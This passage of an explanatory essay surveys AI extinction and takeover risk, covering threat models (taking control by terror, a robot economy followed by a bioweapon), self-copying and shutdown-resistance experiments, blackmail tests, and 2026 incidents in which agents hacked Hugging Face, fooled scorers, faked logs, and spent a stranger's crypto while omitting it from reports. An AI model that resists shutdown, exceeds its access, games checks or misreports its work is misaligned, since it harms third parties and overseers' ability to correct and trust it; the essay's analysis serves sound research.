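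The fourth requirement, that the AI be able to survive without people, also fits some of the three cases better than others. The Sociable's list of the minimum capabilities that the report requires for the greenhouse gas case doesn't include it. This makes sense, because the gases would go on heating the planet for centuries after the AI had stopped working. An AI would have to be indifferent to its own survival to choose such a plan. Most of the arguments for power-seeking assume that an AI would want to survive, but a system whose only goal was extinction would have no reason to keep running after achieving it. RAND's requirement is much more convincing for a disaster in which the AI has to pursue survivors for a long time.

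### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that campaigns on the danger, replied that RAND had skipped the most important step, which is taking control. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They kill enough people to make further resistance look pointless. The group cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants, and led the Netherlands to surrender. An AI that won control this way could then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

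If an AI gained secure control, several of the obstacles RAND identified would shrink. An island community can survive an epidemic by closing its harbour, but that wouldn't protect it from an AI that had centuries to act. The AI would no longer have to hide, and it could keep human technicians at work until it had machines to replace them. So we can't use the 800,000 survivors in RAND's hypothetical pandemic to estimate how many people would survive a takeover.

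But the Rotterdam example doesn't show that control is easy to get. The bombing led to surrender because a German army was already fighting in the Netherlands and could occupy it afterwards. An AI would need an equivalent force, made up of robots or people willing to serve it, almost everywhere, including in the nine countries with nuclear weapons. It would also have to keep control. The German occupation ended after five years, largely because other countries had not surrendered.

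The Observatory also objects that RAND's researchers were trying to guess the plans of something far cleverer than they are, and gave no reason why it would use only three methods. This is a fair criticism of any claim that AI could not kill everyone, but taken too far it makes the danger impossible to argue against, because a critic can answer every obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would think of something. It's more useful to say that RAND tested three direct methods of killing and did not settle whether AI could take over.

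### Would an AI in control kill people?

An AI that had already taken control might have little reason to kill anyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. The average combines futures in which nearly everyone survives with futures in which everyone dies, so it is not a prediction that half of humanity would die.

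Greenblatt describes three ways people might die. Killing them might help the AI win or keep power. The AI might specifically want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to death. Or its industry might expand until the planet became unlivable, for example by boiling the oceans or taking apart the living world for energy and materials. He expects this expansion to kill everyone if the AI has no motive to prevent it.

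An AI wouldn't need a strong motive to spare people. Greenblatt estimates that keeping them alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. The AI might accept this because it cares about people a little, perhaps as a side effect of its training, or because others might reward it for sparing them. He suggests the reward could come from aliens the AI might meet one day, or through "acausal trade", a kind of bargain between parties who can never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. Readers who find the second reason too exotic can still rely on the first, but they would have less reason for optimism than he does.

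He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to spare people, and an 80% chance that a small motive would be enough, which makes the chance of both about 70%. A small motive might not be enough if the AI is impatient and minds even a month's delay, if several AI systems are racing each other and can't risk slowing down, or if sparing people is such a low priority that the AI never does it. He then raises the figure, mainly because the AI might care about people a good deal more than this.

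| Cause of death, given a takeover | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| Winning or keeping power | About 25% of people on average, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |

The last column adds up to a little under 25%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points and brings the average share of people killed to about half. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and the numbers are best read as a summary of his opinions. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he later raised the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity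 to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. If that 25% is for expansion alone and the other rows stay the same, the column's total rises to about a third.

He counts a takeover as causing extinction if everyone is dead within 300 years. He also counts some drastic changes to a person's mind as death, but not agreeing to become a digital copy. The 25% is therefore not exactly the chance that every living human dies in the ordinary sense.

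Estimates for takeover and extinction can be very different. Carlsmith's original figures gave a 5.4% chance that almost all of humanity would permanently lose power by 2070. If a quarter of such outcomes ended in extinction, the chance of extinction by that route would be about 1.4%. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from sources that define their scenarios differently, but someone can be quite worried about disempowerment and still think extinction unlikely.

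Several readers objected to the idea that a little caring would be enough for an AI to spare humanity. One argued that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, but still give them up for one more galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI sets aside a tiny share of whatever it has for people. He also argued that even people who mostly care about maximizing welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

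The reply shows that such a motive is possible, but most of the evidence for it comes from humans. Whether training would give an AI the same disposition is as uncertain as training's other effects. Another reader of the same list of motives put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Most of this reader's disagreement with Greenblatt comes from that estimate.

People also disagree about whether killing would help an AI take over. *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI might kill because clever opponents are dangerous to leave alive. Greenblatt pointed out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because mass killing provokes resistance. His critics answered that a dictator needs subjects to rule, while an AI with enough robots wouldn't need anyone. The critics are right about this difference in motive, but an AI without enough robots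 would still depend on human workers, and even a well-equipped one might do better if nobody felt they had to fight. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is only slightly stronger than humanity, since it would then have more to fear from people.

### A robot economy, then extinction

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, starts from the present, whereas RAND started from extinction and asked what could cause it. Kokotajlo's team repeatedly asked what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. They then wrote two endings, one in which the United States slows down and brings in outside oversight, and one in which it races ahead.

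In the race ending, the government uses a superintelligent AI to industrialize as quickly as possible, without realizing that the AI is deceiving it. By 2029 robots do most of the useful work, and people live on a luxurious basic income or keep doing their old jobs for show. Everyone knows the AI systems could overpower them, but people trust the systems more with each week that passes without an incident. In 2030, once there are enough robots, the AI releases a biological weapon, and drones kill the few survivors in places such as bunkers and submarines.

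This story meets all four of RAND's requirements. The AI uses persuasion to keep the public calm and discredit its opponents. People give it control of physical systems because factories and robots are useful to them, and the robots then let it run without human maintainers. The AI also reaches the isolated survivors. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, after it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

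By the time the AI starts killing people in the scenario, it has already captured the political institutions, and people could not take power back if they wanted to. Greenblatt thinks that killing people at the end of the story makes almost no difference to the AI's chances of taking over, and that killing them earlier would only have risked a stronger reaction. The extinction therefore needs its own explanation, because the AI would have lost little by leaving people alive. A reader could find everything up to 2029 believable and still doubt that the AI would kill people in 2030.

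A story like this can show that a sequence of events is coherent and give readers specific steps to dispute, but it can't show how likely the sequence is. Adding detail tends to make a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable, since every detail has to come true. The *AI 2027* team says it aimed for predictive accuracy but was describing one of many possible futures. Readers could easily mistake the date in the title for a firm forecast. During the writing, Kokotajlo's median estimate for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander says the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

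The story also lacks detail where a sceptic would most want it. The government never finds out in time, the opponents never win, and the robots work well enough to replace a whole industrial workforce within a few years. These events are possible, but the writers chose them, and in the slowdown ending they have people make different choices.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

RAND used a role-play exercise called "Robot Insurgency" to study how people might respond to AI systems that had already escaped control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as senior US officials advising the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

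The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, a week later, the players learned that AI agents had acted on their own. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not state their goals or reply to messages.

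The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If rogue AI agents had launched it, they wanted China's help to shut down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly do both, and Smith and colleagues report that players looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

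The players also found that they didn't know how to carry out many of their decisions. They wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but had no list of what to disconnect, and they doubted that the government could order a shutdown of machines that private companies had built and installed, some of them imported. Their ideas for attacking the agents ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In one run, players realized that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks needed to coordinate any of this. In another discussion, players could not agree whether to encourage civilians to smash dangerous machines, since the country might need the same machines to recover.

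Many players thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible, partly because the agents were already everywhere when the scenario's second turn began. The exercise assumed that AI could escape and spread on this scale, so the players' pessimism is not evidence that it could. The scenario also did not cover whether humans would go extinct. The exercises are better evidence of how people might react to such an attack, since all four groups needed to know who the attacker was before they could settle on a response.

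Even that evidence is limited, because the players had no preparation and only two hours, whereas real officials would have help from staff, intelligence agencies and the AI companies. The officials would also have more to lose, and rivals abroad would be making their own decisions under the same uncertainty. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a fast way to identify the attacker, or a ready-made plan to criticize. This would help show which preparations make a difference.

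## Laboratory tests of autonomy, self-copying and persuasion

RAND's exercises assumed that AI agents could escape and spread. Researchers have separately tested several of the abilities involved, including working for long periods without help, self-copying and persuasion. They have also tested whether models resist being switched off. These tests can show that a system is able to do something, or that it sometimes does it in a particular situation. They are much less useful for predicting what would happen outside the laboratory, where nobody has arranged the situation and people may be trying to stop the system.

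### How long a task AI can finish alone

The best-known measure of autonomy is the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent would succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the group updates as it tests new models, describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

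P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If b is 1, for example, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can complete, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

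METR regards any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, a warning it added in May 2026 along with its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One of the last estimates below that limit, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, is still very rough. METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She takes the trend seriously but not the exact number. In January 2026 she had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she thought that prediction was much too conservative.

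Long tasks are hard to measure partly because METR has to time people doing them. For a week-long task, it has to find a skilled person with a free week, and if that person fails, there is no time to record. When METR (2026) introduced its current set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long ones. The best models also complete most of the tasks, and without enough failures it is hard to estimate the task length at which a model would succeed half the time.

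The scale also has problems for shorter tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Both are tenfold increases, so a steady line on METR's chart can represent quite uneven progress.

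A newer difficulty is that models cheat on the tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some runs, the model got hold of hidden tests or answers instead of solving the problem, so the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs. An agent that cheats is less useful than its score suggests, but its cheating is also a small case of misalignment, because its developers didn't want it to cheat.

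The most important objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work, because the tasks suit someone new to a project and most jobs involve other people and less definite goals. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models had to grade philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. But models are improving at this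 kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay by the technology writer Naam, compares METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on 4-hour tasks in early 2026, and forecasters who extend the trend to newer models get task lengths at least 33 times as long as Naam's.

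Part of this gap comes from different baselines for how long a task takes a person. METR's task times describe a competent newcomer, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold, which is still substantial. His estimates also depend on his own corrections for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. But the company figures are more relevant to the extinction argument, because an AI trying to escape human control would have no tidy instructions and nobody to tell it whether a step had worked. Neither set of figures covers physical work, so an agent that could finish a month-long programming project might still have no way to replace a failed electrical transformer.

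### Self-copying

An AI system that could copy itself onto other computers would be harder to switch off. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed the first successful self-copying by an AI in December 2024. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 made a separate, running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so in 90%.

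In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues extended the experiment to 32 systems, with ten trials each, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They told each system to replicate itself but not how. It had to move its own files onto a target machine, install whatever was missing and start a copy that answered messages and didn't depend on the original. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are imprecise because each comes from only ten trials. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

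The main objection is that the experimenters had removed most of the obstacles. The systems had their own model files and access to the target, a virtual machine on the researchers' own server. Nobody was watching for intruders or trying to delete the copies. Pan and colleagues chose open models, which anyone can download, because a copy of a system built on a closed model such as OpenAI's would still depend on OpenAI's servers and would stop working if the company shut them down. To escape in the same way, a closed model would first have to steal its own files. Anyone with the right hardware could already copy the models that succeeded, so in these cases the copying added little danger.

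The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has instead tested the components of self-copying. Its test set, described in *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), has 86 tasks in 20 groups, including buying computing power, getting a model's files out of a system and keeping copies running. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said the success rate had risen from under 5% for 2023 models to over 60% for the best models two years later. It still judged a real attempt unlikely to succeed.

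The rise and the judgement are compatible because an agent has to complete every step to escape. If an escape took five steps and an agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. In practice, the chances vary between steps. Black and colleagues found that models were fairly good at setting up copies on rented computers but struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require, or to keep copies running reliably. An agent could also retry a failed step if the failure didn't alert anyone. The Fudan experiments tested the whole process under easy conditions, while the British tests covered harder parts of it separately, so neither shows a system escaping people who are trying to contain it.

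A successful copy still needs hardware and electricity that people supply. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the 123-billion-parameter model takes up about 250 gigabytes of memory, so it needs several specialized processors working together. The smallest successful model needs about 30 gigabytes and can run on a powerful home computer, but it is much less capable. The owner of a hijacked machine may notice that it has slowed down or that the electricity bill has gone up. A thousand copies in different places would be much harder to find, but they would all stop if they lost power for long enough. Self-copying could therefore make an AI harder to stop, but it would hardly help the AI keep running if humans died out.

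### Resisting shutdown, and blackmail

Pan and colleagues also tested whether systems could avoid being shut down. The systems did so, but the researchers had instructed them to, so the result showed ability rather than inclination. In another variant, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself elsewhere without explicit instruction.

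In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether models would resist being shut down. It gave each model a series of easy maths problems and, partway through, warned it that the computer was about to shut down, which would leave the remaining problems unsolved. The model was able to disable the shutdown mechanism. Over more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several sometimes did so to keep working. Under one set of conditions, one model did so 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

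Unclear instructions are a more ordinary explanation for this behavior, though it closely resembles the case of the coffee robot. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and weren't clearly told which came first. When they told the models they retested that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade also found that the wording made a large difference. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

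Ambiguity probably explains much of the behaviour, but it doesn't easily explain the cases where the instruction explicitly forbade interference. An operator who wants to stop a machine cares more about whether it stops than why it didn't, but the cause affects the remedy. If the problem is unclear wording, developers can write clearer instructions and train models to give shutdown priority. If training has produced a more general habit of working around obstacles, better wording will help less. In either case, the experiment gave the model access to its off switch. A data centre's staff can cut the power from outside, and the experiment doesn't suggest that any of these models could prevent that.

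Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, tested whether models would harm people in pursuit of a goal. They gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him 96% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% of runs. In a more extreme scenario, where the executive was trapped in a dangerously hot server room, most models cancelled the alert that would have brought help. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

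Critics find the scenarios contrived. The inbox contained little besides a threat and a convenient secret, so a model that continues stories in familiar ways might well do what the plot seemed to require. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares such research to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes and used weak controls. Lynch and colleagues admitted that they had deliberately closed off the harmless options, and said they knew of no case of such behaviour in real use.

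They replied that a safety test is supposed to put a system under unusual pressure, and that models will meet unusual situations as companies give them more access and less supervision. They also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs in which it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This seems to count against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction. But a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what caused its behaviour, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. If the difference is genuine, it also makes tests less reliable, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test may behave worse in real use.

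The study shows that ordinary training in 2025 did not reliably stop models from harming people when harm looked like the only way to reach a goal. The 96% blackmail rate applies to the test scenario, not to office assistants in ordinary use, and the study can't show how often a model would end up in such a situation on its own. The unauthorized actions of AI agents against real organizations in 2026 are better evidence on that question.

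### Getting people to help

An AI without robots would need people to act for it. The most careful evidence on whether AI can persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

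The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well, since the best could win £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and were paid for their research.

| Human persuaders | Conversations | Average shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 1,108 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 975 | 6.9 points |
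| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 993 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 1,030 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 1,081 | 9.7 points |

AI shifted opinions by about 13 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 275 people individually, and none had an estimated effect that large. Coaching let debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they were still less persuasive than the AI.

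The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive the conversation was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

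The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

These effects had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who responded from the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its participants got another chance to give, and neither the AI nor the canvassers made a detectable difference.

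The main objection is that the setting was unusually favourable to the AI. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and agreed to talk to a stranger, whereas most people would close the window long before 14 minutes were up. They also risked very little, since they were only asked to give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Handing over a password would be a much bigger step, and joining a plot bigger still. The AI was also following the researchers' instructions, so the experiments measure how persuasive it was, not what it would choose to persuade people of.

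These experiments didn't test whether AI can organize thousands of people, which is a different problem from persuading one. AI has an obvious advantage in scale because it can hold thousands of conversations at once. But an organizer also has to keep people committed after the conversation ends, check that they have done the work, settle their quarrels and keep them from comparing what they've been told. Secrecy also gets much harder as a group grows. If each recruit had a 1% chance of reporting the scheme, independently of the others, the chance that nobody reported it would be about 90% with ten recruits and about 1 in 23,000 with a thousand.

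An AI could avoid much of this difficulty by not telling anyone about the scheme. The technicians in the earlier freight-company example needed only an ordinary job. In that case the crucial abilities would be hiring and managing, for which there is much less evidence. The AI might also need to persuade only a few well-placed people, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention the staff who audit AI systems as a possible target.

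In an early test in 2023, the group that later became METR studied OpenAI's GPT-4. The model asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit for help with one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later pointed out how much the researchers had guided the model, including by carrying out its steps on the website. This single episode shows that a model could produce a useful lie, but not that it could find and hire someone unaided.

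In Anthropic's Project Vend, in 2025, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It could email a partner firm, Andon Labs, to request paid physical labour such as restocking the shelves, and people did what it asked. But Claude hadn't recruited them, because Andon Labs had set up the experiment and supplied the staff. Claude also lost money, and at one point promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It evidently had more trouble running the business than getting people to carry out a machine's reasonable requests. An AI that depended on hired workers would have to keep earning enough to pay them.

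### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

Bengio and colleagues considered much of this evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. They judged that current AI systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but that these abilities were not advanced enough to make it possible. They noted that systems were getting better at working autonomously.

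That assessment came before the June persuasion results and METR's November update. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it grew nearly fivefold between February and November. The abilities needed to escape human control may not have grown as fast, since they include judgement and dealing with active opponents as well as programming.

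## AI agents that acted without authorization in 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. Two detailed accounts of the attack came out on the same day in August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning on behalf of METR and Redwood Research.

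### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent got a target program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The instructions said an agent would fail if it used any other route. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. For safety, it relied on isolation, which was supposed to keep the agents from reaching the internet or each other.

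Many of ExploitGym's tasks were unintentionally impossible, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a particular weakness can be exploited. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed once they had found a way to communicate. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

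### How the attack unfolded

In May 2026, agents in training at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, which the company let them use to install what they needed. Some agents then used the store to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI saw signs of this. On June 27, after a security alert, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. A week later, the agents' heavy use of the store crashed it, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control. The company rebuilt the store, which wiped the agents' notes, and restarted the tests on July 7.

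On July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in the rebuilt store. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check their records for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by handing in the flags they already had.

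An agent with an unusually large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others adopted commands such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting each other's work, though they still got into conflicts. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed online, and early the next day it found a way to extract private data from the company's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join, and about 700 took part in all. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several parts. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

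At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their own systems, and the next day they found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those logins because of the break-in (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI then stopped the tests, and by July 25 it had stopped all training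 and use of the research model.

### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and neither report describes a wish to hurt anyone. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

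The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their limits. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would manipulate a real person. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

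Many agents were also inclined to tamper with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The agents were nearly always trying to deceive the automated scorer and rarely seemed concerned with people. But a technique that hides cheating from a scorer could also hide it from a human who relies on the same records.

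The attack gives mixed support to instrumental convergence. Much as the theory predicts, two-thirds of the 100 agents showed a general interest in getting logins or shared computing resources, which would help with almost any way of cheating. The theory fits less well with the agents that risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then agreed to the sacrifice, reasoning that it was "rational". Many of these agents had less to lose because they believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing a flag they weren't supposed to have, but they still were not trying to stay in operation at any cost.

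The agents' motives are less certain than the order of events. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine, agreed with them in advance on seven questions, and could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading and sort the motives. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

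### Other cases in 2026

Around the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the open internet. Nobody intended the harm, but this is weaker evidence of autonomy than the Hugging Face attack, because people had put the models in a hacking test and accidentally left real systems within reach.

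Agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, according to Wijk and colleagues, who cite an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. Communicating through whatever shared system is available therefore doesn't seem to be unique to OpenAI's research model.

More cases involving OpenAI emerged in the autumn. Reuters revealed that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, which OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). An OpenAI agent also bypassed the controls on an Australian government website and opened non-public files, though there was no sign of patient records, according to *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026). In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents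 and introduced a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It disclosed four more in October and rated two of these "critical", but took months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

A smaller incident than the Hugging Face attack involved a single OpenAI model. On June 26 it was working on a cryptocurrency app and needed test tokens, which have no real value. When the free sources failed, it found a stranger's wallet that it could open because the recovery phrase was public. It considered whether spending the tokens would be unethical, decided that they were worthless and probably abandoned, and spent them. Its final report left this out. OpenAI only found out on September 25, when it extended its monitoring to old records, according to Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI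 tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, a Vietnamese news article. The owner lost nothing of value, but the model had treated its own judgement that the act was harmless as permission.

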